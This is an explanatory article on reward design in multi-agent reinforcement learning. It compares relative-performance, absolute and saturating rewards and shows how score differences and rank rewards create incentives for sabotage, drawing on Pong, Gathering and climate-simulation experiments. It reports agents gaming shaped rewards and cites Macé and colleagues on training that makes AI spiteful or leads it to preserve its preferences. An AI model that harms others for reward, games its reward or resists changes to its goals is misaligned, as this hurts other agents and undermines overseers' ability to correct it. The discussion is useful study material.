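# Saturating Targets versus Relative-Performance Rewards in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

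## Rewards, learning agents and shared environments

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. Each agent receives rewards, which are numbers that depend on what has happened, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward. Researchers have applied the method to robots that fetch goods in warehouses and programs that trade in electronic markets. The designer's choice of rewards affects how the agents treat one another. One option is a relative-performance term, a part of an agent's reward that rises when other agents do worse, such as a score difference or a rank. Another is a saturating reward, which rises towards a level that the designer counts as enough and then flattens.

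### One agent

Reinforcement learning with a single agent runs in a loop. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, for example its own position on a map, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in every state. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end state.

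The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, a reward function and a rule for where episodes start. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information relevant to what happens next, so the agent gains nothing by remembering how it got there. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the agent usually starts out knowing neither the transition probabilities nor the reward function. It has to try actions and see what follows. Nobody shows it the right action, and the immediate reward is an unreliable guide, because an action that yields little reward now may lead to states where the agent can get much more.

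For this reason the agent's objective is the return, the sum of its rewards over an episode, and not the next reward. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which gives the discounted return

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. A γ near 0 produces a short-sighted agent, while a γ near 1 gives distant rewards almost full weight. The factor also has a second reading: 1 − γ is the probability that the episode breaks off after any given step. With γ below 1 the return stays finite even in an environment that never ends, since it cannot exceed the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, that is, the highest average over everything that chance might do.

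Albrecht and colleagues show that changing the discount factor γ alone can change the optimal policy, using the example of a Mars rover that receives a reward of 10 for returning to its base. A steep path leads there in one step, but with probability 0.5 the rover falls down a cliff, for a reward of −10. The longer route passes two sites, and reaching each one gives a reward of −1. The rover gets stuck on the way to the first site with probability 0.1 and on the way to the second with probability 0.2, for a reward of −3 in either case. The steep path has an expected return of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, whatever the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, the long route has an expected return of 4.1 and is optimal. With γ = 0.5, the reward at the end of the long route is discounted to a quarter, the route's expected return drops just below 0, and the steep path is optimal.

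The best behaviour therefore depends on the objective somebody chooses. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) make the general point that the quantity an agent maximises is chosen by the system designer and is not a property of the environment.

### Several agents

When several agents share an environment, each chooses an action, and the combination, called the joint action, determines the next state. Each agent receives its own reward, which can depend on what every agent did. Game theorists call this model a stochastic game, or Markov game. It reduces to a Markov decision process when there is only one agent, and to a normal-form game when there is only one state and one round. A normal-form game with two players can be written as a table of rewards.

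Other learners make each agent's task harder because the environment it faces changes as they learn, whereas a lone agent's environment follows fixed rules. A policy that was once the best may become a poor one. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) describe this as a moving-target problem in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. The best policy for an agent therefore depends on what the others do. A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's expected return against given policies of the others. If every agent plays a best response to the rest, their policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. A game may have several equilibria, and some of them can be bad for everyone.

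How the agents' rewards relate to one another determines what kind of game they are in:

- In a **zero-sum game** the agents' rewards always add up to zero, so that one's gain is another's loss. Chess is an example if the winner receives +1, the loser −1 and both receive 0 for a draw.
- In a **fully cooperative game** all agents receive the same reward, so anything that helps one helps all.
- In a **mixed-motive game** the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

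Textbooks also use the term general-sum game, which places no restriction on the rewards and so covers mixed-motive games along with the rest.

The same physical setting can produce different kinds of game, depending on the reward function. Albrecht and colleagues use a foraging task in which robots move around a grid and collect items. Every robot and every item has a level, and a group of robots next to an item can collect it if their levels add up to at least the item's level. If every robot receives +1 whenever any of them collects an item, the game is fully cooperative, and a robot's reward doesn't depend on which robot reaches an item first. If only the robots that took part in collecting an item receive a reward, the game is mixed-motive, because the robots compete for items that one can collect alone but still need each other for the rest.

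Players in a mixed-motive game can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another possible outcome. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because whatever one player gains the other loses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a normal-form game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the textbook's version, both receive −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the other −5. Defecting is better against a cooperator (0 instead of −1) and against a defector (−3 instead of −5), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would be better off if both cooperated.

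### Reward shaping

Designers sometimes change a reward function only to help the agent learn faster. An agent that plays football and is rewarded only for goals takes many actions before each reward, with little indication of which ones mattered. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide learning, but the agent may learn to collect those rewards instead of playing well. For example, if a designer gives +1 for each step towards the ball and no penalty for steps away from it, an agent can earn more by walking back and forth than by playing.

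Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping without this defect, which they set out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer assigns to every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, for instance a number that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives in addition to its ordinary reward

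F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This works because the additions cancel over an episode. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which discounting multiplies by γ, so its −γΦ(s₁) term cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first step. The same happens at every later step. If the end state has potential 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the return of every policy shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. In the football example, with γ = 1, an agent that steps away from the ball loses exactly what it gained by stepping towards it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environments.

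The result also holds for several agents. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, gave each agent its own potential and proved that the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original. They also proved the converse, so adding a reward of another form can change the equilibria.

This guarantee covers only which equilibria exist, so it doesn't establish which of them, if any, the agents will learn to reach. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that potential-based shaping can raise or lower the agents' actual performance, depending on the scenario and the potential. The guarantee also assumes that the agent maximises the plain sum of its rewards. Vamplew and colleagues warn that it may fail if a designer passes the combined rewards through a non-linear function, and a curve that flattens is one such function.

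*ARMS* (2026) gives a broader condition under which changing the rewards is harmless. It considers deterministic environments and compares reward functions by how they rank trajectories, the complete courses an episode can take. If an agent's old and new reward functions rank its possible trajectories in the same order, whatever the other agents do, its best responses stay the same, even if the sizes of the rewards change greatly. If this holds for every agent, the Nash equilibria also stay the same.

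Relative-performance terms and saturating rewards can disturb that order. A relative-performance term rises when others do worse, so it can make an outcome where the agent itself gets less rank above one where it gets more. A saturating reward goes flat, which can turn a strict preference for more into a tie. These changes alter what the agent is rewarded for, and a designer who makes them usually wants a different best policy. The shaping theorems therefore give no assurance here, and one has to work out case by case which behaviour the new reward favours.

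### Good enough instead of best

So far the agent has always looked for the best policy it can find. The idea of settling for less comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who doubted that people have the information or computing power to find the best option in any complex situation. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) proposed a chooser who sorts outcomes only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, like a house owner who will accept any offer of $15,000 or more. One reason Simon gave for treating $16,000 and $25,000 alike is that offers may arrive one at a time, and the owner may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In a Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described this procedure, which he called satisficing, as a search in which the decision maker decides how good an alternative to look for and stops at the first one that meets that aspiration. The aspiration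 level, the payoff that counts as good enough, tends to rise where good alternatives are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) applied the idea to learning agents. Its basic agent repeats its last action if the payoff met its aspiration level and otherwise picks an action at random. Satisficing in this sense is a rule for when to stop searching, so it differs from a saturating reward, which is a feature of what the agent earns.

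### The harvest example

A small invented example allows reward functions to be compared by arithmetic. Two agents, A and B, harvest from a shared stock. Each needs 10 units, and each ends the episode with 12 if they leave each other alone. Either agent can sabotage the other, which reduces its own total by 1 unit and the other's by 3. The 3 units are destroyed, so the saboteur does not gain them. If both agents sabotage each other, each ends with 12 − 1 − 3 = 8 units.

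| | B leaves A alone | B sabotages A |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B alone** | A 12, B 12 | A 9, B 11 |
| **A sabotages B** | A 11, B 9 | A 8, B 8 |

Each act of sabotage destroys 4 units in total. A lone saboteur still has more than it needs, but its victim falls 1 unit short. If both agents sabotage, both fall short. This case is much simpler than the environments in which researchers train agents, where episodes are long and an agent must first discover that it can do harm. As in many of those environments, though, there is enough for everyone if nobody interferes.

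The numbers in the table are units of harvest, not rewards. Whether an agent has any reason to sabotage the other depends on how the designer converts harvest into reward.

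## Rewards for beating others

A designer can build competition into any environment by subtracting from each agent's result a share of what the others achieved. Suppose n agents finish an episode with results x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, for example units harvested. Agent i then receives

reward of i = xᵢ − β × (mean result of the other agents)

where the weight β (beta) sets how much the comparison counts. At β = 0 the reward is absolute. At β = 1 with two agents, it is the score difference.

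Economists use almost the same formula for competing fund managers. Lacker and Zariphopoulou (2017), in *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*, assume that each manager cares about their own wealth minus θ times the average wealth of all managers. This equals (1 − θ) × own wealth + θ × (own wealth − average wealth), so raising θ shifts a manager's concern from absolute to relative wealth. Their average includes the manager's own wealth, but they note that excluding it is equivalent if one adjusts the parameters.

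### Why the game becomes zero-sum

Each result xⱼ enters the sum of all rewards in two ways. It counts once in full, in agent j's own reward. It also enters the average that each of the other n − 1 agents faces, with weight β/(n − 1) each time, which subtracts β × xⱼ in total. Adding up over all agents gives

sum of rewards = (1 − β) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

At β = 1 the game is zero-sum, even if the environment has plenty for everyone or the agents could produce far more by working together. With β between 0 and 1, the agents' combined reward rises by only 1 − β for each extra unit of the total result. With β above 1, their combined reward rises when the total result falls.

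In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff difference is 0 whether both players cooperate or both defect, so the rewards no longer reflect that mutual defection leaves both worse off. A lone defector has a difference of 0 − (−5) = 5, so defection is now best and there is no dilemma. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, point out that the payoff-difference version of any symmetric two-player game is a symmetric zero-sum game, and that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game can be produced this way. They also prove that such a game, if it has finitely many actions, has an equilibrium in single fixed actions unless it resembles rock-paper-scissors, where every action loses to some other action. In a game like that, an agent that always switches to the best reply would never settle. Symmetric games with only two actions, like the harvest,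 cannot have this problem.

In the harvest example, sabotage changes an absolute reward by −1, whatever the other agent does, so neither agent has a reason to do it. Under a score difference the victim's loss counts as a gain, and the change is −1 + 3 = +2. The table of rewards becomes:

| | B leaves A alone | B sabotages A |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B alone** | A 0, B 0 | A −2, B +2 |
| **A sabotages B** | A +2, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

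Each agent now does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and end with 8 units. Each gets a reward of 0, the same as if both had ended with 12 units.

A smaller weight β doesn't necessarily prevent sabotage. Sabotage changes the saboteur's reward by −1 + 3β, so it raises that reward whenever β is above one third. At β = 0.5, each agent receives 6 if both refrain and 4 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur receives 6.5 and its victim 3.5. The designer has thus created a Prisoner's Dilemma in an environment that had none. Agreeing to stop would raise both agents' rewards at β = 0.5, but not at β = 1.

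### More than two agents

With more agents, harm to a single rival has less effect on the average. Suppose an agent pays a cost c to reduce one rival's result by h. Its own result falls by c and the mean of the others falls by h/(n − 1), so its reward changes by −c + βh/(n − 1). Sabotage pays when

c < βh/(n − 1).

With c = 1, h = 3 and β = 1, the change from sabotage is +2 with two agents, +0.5 with three, 0 with four and −0.25 with five.

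The dilution depends on the harm falling on one rival. If an agent loses c by an act that takes h from every other agent, the mean of the others falls by h, and the agent's reward changes by −c + βh regardless of n. In a harvest with 200 agents, an agent that gives up 1 unit to destroy 3 units of each other agent's crop gains 2 in reward at β = 1, the same as with one rival, though the group loses 598 units. A large population therefore offers no protection where agents can damage something that all the others depend on, such as a shared water supply.

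By the same arithmetic, an agent that gives a rival g units lowers its own reward by βg/(n − 1), even if it gives up nothing of its own. A relative term therefore also discourages agents from sharing useful information or clearing a path that others use.

Evolutionary biologists have a version of the sabotage condition with β = 1. In a population of fixed size, natural selection can favour an animal that harms others at a cost to itself, because the harm reduces competition for its own offspring. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) gives the condition for indiscriminate harm as a cost smaller than the harm divided by N − 1, where N is the population size. Earlier biologists had called such behaviour spiteful, but Patel and colleagues classify it as selfish because the animal ends up with more surviving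 offspring than it otherwise would. The same distinction applies to learning agents. Spite means valuing the frustration of others' preferences as an end in itself, at least under some conditions. An agent that sabotages because its reward contains a score difference is instead serving its own reward, and it would stop if harming others no longer increased that reward.

### Rank and winner-takes-all

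Many competitions reward rank instead of margin. A winner-takes-all reward gives 1 to the agent with the best result and 0 to everyone else. These rewards add up to 1, so the agents again divide a fixed sum, but an agent now gains from harming another only if the harm can change the ranking.

A reward for winning can make it worthwhile to sabotage one rival even when there are many. Take a harvest with five agents, where sabotaging one rival would not raise an agent's reward under the averaging formula. If A has 12 units, one rival has 13 and the other three have 10 each, then sabotaging the leader leaves A with 11 and the leader with 10, and A wins. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics literature, gives the general argument. A contestant's expected payoff is the loser's prize, plus the probability of winning times the gap between the prizes, minus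 the cost of effort and sabotage. If a contestant expects one rival to beat all the others, only harm to that rival affects the contestant's chance of winning, so the contestant directs all sabotage at that rival.

Much of the evidence on people fits this account. In laboratory contests that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, players who led at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage than the rest, and the prospect of becoming a target made players work less in earlier rounds. In theory, talented players may even stay out of such contests. Narrowing the gap between prizes reduces the incentive to sabotage, but also the incentive to make an effort. After Spanish football widened the gap by awarding more points for a win, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders and committed more fouls. Even removing the prize may not prevent sabotage, because in one experiment people on a fixed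 wage paid to impair others' performance once they learned how they ranked.

Rank rewards also change how much risk is worth taking. An agent rewarded only for first place may prefer a 10% chance of scoring 100 and a 90% chance of scoring 0 to a reliable 90 that never wins, although the gamble's expected score is only 10. The averaging formula does not have this effect on an agent that maximises its expected return, because the expected difference depends only on expected results.

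Rewarding the winner of a forecasting contest can lead contestants to take more risk or less. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes that organisers like a single large prize because it attracts more interest than small payments to everyone, but that it can push forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, explain that a weak forecaster gains by exaggerating, which lowers the expected score but widens the spread of possible scores. A forecaster who is far ahead gains by understating their confidence, which narrows the spread. Suppose one contestant knows that each event has a likely outcome with probability 0.9, while the others know nothing and report 0.5. Under the squared-error score that Monroe and colleagues use, an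 honest report of 0.9 beats 0.5 if more than 70% of the events go the likely way. A report of 0.7 has a lower expected score but wins if more than 60% do.

Monroe and colleagues prove that in this setting such distortions persist in long contests, contrary to a common earlier view, and that honest reporting by everyone is not an equilibrium however many events there are. They also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks it can win and is sufficiently unsure about the other's forecasts. A winner-takes-all reward therefore distorts behaviour most when the contestants differ clearly in ability and know it.

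### Ranking agents only against those they never play

Tournaments are a common way to find good strategies for mixed-motive games, and they usually reward rank. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld examines the consequences using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Players occasionally get the chance to inflict a loss of 100 on their opponent, without losing anything themselves and without the opponent noticing. A player who cares only about its own total has no reason to do this, but a player rewarded for rank always has a reason, because the opponent may drop below it. Such a player would even give up a small amount of its own score for the chance.

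Oesterheld guesses that the problem is minor in the simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments that have been most common so far, because they offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. More complex games probably offer more. With two participants the game is zero-sum, while in a large field a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. But even in a large field, if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, their match is effectively zero-sum.

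The proposed remedy divides the participants at random into groups A and B. Each strategy plays every strategy in the other group and none in its own, and the organiser ranks each group separately. Participants are therefore not ranked against their opponents, so they gain nothing by lowering an opponent's score.

The split makes each strategy's quality harder to estimate because the strategy meets fewer opponents. With 40 participants, it would meet 39 in an ordinary tournament but only 20 after an even split (Oesterheld puts the number at 19). Outsiders can also bring back the incentive for spite. If the organiser publishes the strategies, anyone can run the full tournament and announce a single winner, and the incentive returns if that winner gains prestige. If the organiser publishes only the scores, an outsider can still compare the two group winners. Publishing only the ranks would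 prevent this comparison, but readers couldn't tell whether second place was close, and participants may gamble more because a near miss earns less credit.

Oesterheld considers paying in proportion to each strategy's own score the most principled scheme, but impractical for a public competition, because it would reward people merely for entering and organisers cannot control the prestige that comes with rank. A designer who trains agents faces neither obstacle, because the designer sets the agents' rewards. The split is useful in training when the designer needs a ranking anyway, for instance to decide which agents to keep. But it requires separate matches, so it does not help when all the ranked agents harvest from the same field.

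### From rewarded harm to spite

So far harm has been a means to a higher reward. An agent trained this way might also come to value harm in itself, and then carry that preference into situations where harm brings no reward. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, worry about this because spite makes destructive conflict more attractive. A spiteful agent minds less when a fight destroys resources on both sides, since the other side's loss is worth something to it. They describe four ways in which training could produce such a preference:

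- **Commitment.** Others who believe that an agent will accept large losses in order to hurt them may give in to its demands. Training can then favour spite because of how others respond to it.
- **A stand-in for reward.** If training keeps the agent with the highest score, then harming the others raises the chance of being that agent. A preference for harming them closely tracks what training selects for.
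- **Imitation.** A system that learns from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing may copy the preference along with the behaviour.
- **Faulty generalisation.** A tendency that made sense in training may go too far elsewhere. For example, agents may settle into cooperation that rests on a threat of endless punishment. Since nobody ever has to carry out the threat, training never corrects its harshness.

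Macé and colleagues recommend, among other things, selecting agents on absolute instead of relative performance and replacing zero-sum training games with other tasks that develop the same abilities. They propose acting during training because an agent will generally try to preserve its preferences, so a preference formed then may last. They hope this would reduce the danger even from a system whose goals its developers otherwise failed to get right.

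Selecting on absolute performance removes the reason to use spite as a stand-in for reward, but not the other reasons for spite. An agent that frightens others into giving way can earn more in absolute terms, so Macé and colleagues also suggest removing from training games like Chicken, in which one player's boldness makes the other's less profitable. It is uncertain how often relative rewards would produce spite, because the same rewards could produce an agent that wants a high rank and harms others only when this helps. Macé and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and they say evidence that neural networks don't form goals about other agents' preferences would count against it.

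Macé and colleagues also consider whether reducing spite could backfire. If competitors see an AI system with good goals as less spiteful, they may offer it worse deals because they no longer fear its retaliation. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because competitors would have to notice the change and respond to it, and they may lack information about how the system was trained or may have committed themselves beforehand. They also expect reducing spite to matter mainly when alignment has failed, when the system that loses bargaining power does not have good goals anyway. They judge the measure moderately more likely to do good than harm. Their second argument depends on the measure mattering mainly when alignment has failed, because a less feared system with good goals could still lose out.

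### Three similar-looking methods

Several other methods compare agents or subtract one result from another without rewarding harm in the same way. One is inequity aversion, which gives an agent a penalty for unequal results in either direction. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took the formula from behavioural economics:

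reward of i = xᵢ − a/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − g/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over the other agents j. The weight a sets the penalty for envy, which grows with each unit by which others are ahead of the agent, and g sets the penalty for guilt, which grows with each unit by which the agent is ahead of them. In environments with many time steps, agents receive rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards fade. Researchers still use the method as a starting point, for example in *Fairness over Equality* (2026).

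*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) gives the two-agent formula by case. An agent that is behind receives (1 + a)xᵢ − axⱼ, and one that is ahead receives (1 − g)xᵢ + gxⱼ. The envy term therefore rewards relative performance only while the agent is behind, and an agent that is ahead gains when the other does better. In the harvest, starting from 12 units each, a saboteur would end 2 units ahead, but its reward would fall from 12 to 11 − 2g. If B has sabotaged A, A has 9 units to B's 11 and a reward of 9 − 2a. Sabotaging B in return brings both to 8, which is better for A if a is above one half. Strong envy can therefore sustain mutual sabotage once it has started, or deter an agent from starting it. Hughes and colleagues ran experiments on whether such punishment helps agents cooperate.

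Difference rewards have a confusingly similar name but a nearly opposite purpose. They tell each member of a team how much it contributed. If G is the team's result, then agent i receives

Dᵢ = G − (G without agent i).

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, called their version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as if he had never existed. Agent i's actions cannot change the subtracted term, so any action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) adds that the subtraction removes much of the noise from other agents' actions.

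This holds only if the comparison removes every effect of the agent. In the harvest, a designer who merely deletes A's own units from the total gets back A's absolute reward, which ignores the damage to B. If B alone would have harvested 12 units, the correct reward for A is the total minus 12. It falls from 12 to 8 when A sabotages, the full 4 units that the act destroys. The rewards respond to the same act of sabotage as follows, if B leaves A alone:

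| Reward for A | Change when A sabotages B |
|---|---|
| Absolute reward | −1 |
| Score difference | +2 |
| Inequity aversion | −1 − 2g |
| Difference reward | −4 |

Computing what the result would have been without an agent usually requires a simulation or an estimate. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained eight simulated firefighting units and replayed each time step without one unit's action, keeping the random spread of the fire the same. The average burn score (lower is better) fell from 26.6% with a shared team reward to 20.9% with difference rewards. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also credits each agent with the change in the joint outcome when that agent is removed.

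The third method comes from the training of language models. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a score. The training procedure subtracts the group's average score, often also divides by the spread of the scores, and makes answers above the average more likely. This usually creates no reward for sabotage, even though the subtraction resembles the relative-performance formula with β = 1. The answers are usually independent attempts by one model, so one attempt cannot lower another's score, and the average of the other attempts serves as a baseline that reduces noise in learning without favouring any particular answer. Sabotage can be rewarded if the attempts share an environment in which they can interfere with one another, or if a judge scores each answer by comparing it with the rest and an answer can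 influence how the judge assesses the others.

### When comparison is useful

The best argument for relative terms is that they cancel shared luck. In a good year every agent harvests more, and an absolute reward credits all of them for the weather. Suppose each result is the agent's own contribution plus a shared shock with variance s² and private luck with variance v. An absolute reward has noise variance s² + v. Subtracting the mean of the others at β = 1 removes the shared shock but adds their private luck, which leaves v + v/(n − 1). The relative reward is therefore less noisy if s² is greater than v/(n − 1). This threshold falls as agents are added, from v with two agents to v/10 with eleven.

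A designer can get much of this benefit without rewarding sabotage by comparing the agent with others it cannot affect. For example, the other agents could harvest in separate copies of the environment with the same weather. This applies the principle of Oesterheld's split to the baseline.

Cancelling shared luck can also encourage agents to take more shared risk. In Lacker and Zariphopoulou's model of managers with exponential utility, a standard form of risk aversion, competition always leads them to invest more in risky assets. If all the managers trade the same stock, have the same risk tolerance and put a weight of θ = 0.5 on the group's average wealth, each invests twice as much in the stock as without competition. A fall in its price hits everyone, so relative wealth falls less than absolute wealth, and the managers increase their holdings until the remaining risk is as large as before.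 This effect matters when a designer wants cautious agents, but not when agents only maximise expected return, because they are already indifferent to risk.

Competition can also give an agent ever harder opponents. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and the designer doesn't have to invent new challenges. With an absolute reward in a fixed environment, an agent may stop learning once it has mastered the task. Macé and colleagues accept that removing competition could have drawbacks, and say developers would need to show that measures against spite don't significantly reduce what their systems can do. They also make an exception for debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find errors.

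Finally, some tasks are contests. In chess, a player can get a better result only if the opponent gets a worse one, so hindering the opponent, within the rules, is part of playing well. The harvest is not a contest, since each agent needs 10 units however many the other has.

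## What agents trained to beat others do

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles at opposite ends of the screen, and each scores when the other misses the ball. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) gradually turned this contest into a cooperative task by changing a single number.

### Nine versions of Pong

In every version, the player that lost the ball received −1. The other player received ρ (rho), which Tampuu and colleagues lowered from +1 to −1 in steps of 0.25. If a player's result is minus the number of balls it has lost, then

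reward = own result − ρ × the other player's result.

This is the averaging formula for two agents, with ρ as the weight β, so the game is zero-sum at ρ = 1 and the rewards are absolute at ρ = 0. At ρ = −1, both players lose a point whenever either misses, so the game is fully cooperative.

Two separate neural networks learned to control the paddles from the screen images. After training, each pair played ten games. Tampuu and colleagues counted how often the paddles touched each ball before one missed, how often the ball bounced off a side wall between touches (a sign of angled shots), and how many frames passed before a player served again.

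| ρ | Touches per ball | Wall bounces per touch | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

The competitive agents played angled shots and served quickly. The fully cooperative ones sometimes moved both paddles to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball straight back and forth almost indefinitely. They did not always find this pattern, so the number of touches at ρ = −1 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 543.

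Behaviour changed abruptly rather than in proportion to ρ. Agents that lost half a point when the other player missed kept the ball going for only about six touches, while agents that lost three quarters of a point managed hundreds. Tampuu and colleagues suspect that a more accurate learning algorithm would have produced clear cooperation at higher values of ρ, so the value at which behaviour changed may depend more on the algorithm than on the rewards.

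The shortest rallies came at ρ = 0, where neither agent earned anything from the other's mistakes. A likely reason is that an agent cannot lose points while the ball is out of play, so it still has a reason to play difficult shots that make its opponent miss. The serving times fit this explanation. At ρ = 0 and below, the agents had learned not to restart play, since they could only lose points by playing. They took about 400 frames or more to serve, roughly as long as it would take with only occasional random button presses.

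The number of touches is an imperfect measure of cooperation because it also rises with skill. The competitive agents' rallies grew longer during training as both players got better at reaching the ball. The spread of results comes from repeated games between trained agents, not repeated training runs, so it is unclear how closely another run would reproduce the pattern.

### Conflicting goals without comparison

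*Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) gives agents different goals in a simple model of the climate and the economy, whereas Pong's players differ only in which side of the screen they defend. Each agent represents a country or region with its own economic output and stock of knowledge about renewable energy, but all share one atmosphere. Every simulated year, an agent can carry on as before, halve its growth parameter, make renewable energy cheaper relative to fossil fuels, or do both. If no agent acts, the economy stagnates and stays dependent on fossil fuels. An episode succeeds if the simulation reaches a state with no excess carbon and a growing economy.

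Rudd-Jones and colleagues used three reward functions. The sustainability reward rises as the agent moves away from a ceiling on carbon and a floor on output. The growth reward depends on how far the agent's own output is above the floor. The carbon reward rises with atmospheric carbon. They included this extreme case to test adversarial behaviour.

When all agents had the sustainability reward, groups of six and eight succeeded in 90% to 94% of episodes after long training. With one sustainability agent and one growth agent, the success rate was 7%. An agent with the carbon reward overrode whatever its sustainability partner did.

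Rudd-Jones and colleagues call these mixed pairs competitive, but none of the three rewards contains a relative-performance term. The growth reward is absolute, so a growth agent gains nothing merely because another agent's economy shrinks. It even has some reason to limit carbon, which damages its own output, and in the experiment it consistently chose to make renewable energy cheaper. The carbon and sustainability rewards conflict more directly because they favor opposite changes in a shared quantity. The drop from over 90% to 7% is therefore evidence about conflicting goals, and a designer could not have prevented it by removing relative-performance terms.

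In a further experiment, Rudd-Jones and colleagues produced conflict between two agents with the same sustainability reward by reducing the damage that carbon did to one agent's economy. That agent then earned more than its partner, and the pair reached the sustainable state less often. When the damage was cut to a quarter of the normal level, that agent behaved much like a growth agent.

The low success rates may partly reflect how the agents learned. Each treated the others as part of the environment and did not model their goals or how they would respond. Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest that agents able to anticipate or influence other learners might do better with the same rewards.

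### Aggression from absolute rewards

An agent with an absolute reward can also have a reason to harm another directly. It has none in the invented harvest example, where the saboteur gives up 1 unit and its victim loses 3. But if the saboteur could pick up 2 of those 3 units, sabotage would raise its absolute reward by 1 and its score difference by 4. Removing the comparison would then weaken the incentive but not eliminate it.

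*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduces a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples that grow back and receive +1 for each. They can also fire a beam at each other, and an agent hit twice disappears from the game for a set time. Neither agent receives any reward or penalty for this, but the one that remains has all the apples to itself in the meantime.

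Leibo and colleagues varied how fast the apples grew back and how long an agent hit by the beam was removed from the game. They measured aggression as the rate at which agents used the beam while both were present. After 40 million training steps, agents were highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less so where apples were plentiful or removal was brief. Where apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, removing the other agent brought no benefit, and the agents did not learn to attack.

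More capable learners were often more aggressive. Agents that gave more weight to distant rewards used the beam more, probably because removing a rival brings a benefit only later, when the agent can harvest undisturbed. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more, which Leibo and colleagues explain by noting that aiming at a moving opponent is harder than picking apples. In their second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey and earn more if they are close together at the capture. There, larger networks led to more cooperation, because coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone. In both games, greater ability helped agents learn the difficult behaviour that the environment rewarded.

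Gathering shows that scarcity and a means of excluding a rival are enough to produce aggression. Leibo and colleagues did not train agents on score differences, so the game does not show how much more aggressive a relative term in the reward would have made them. Agents with targets can also have an incentive to be aggressive if there is too little for all of them to reach their targets.

### Envy, guilt and reward sharing

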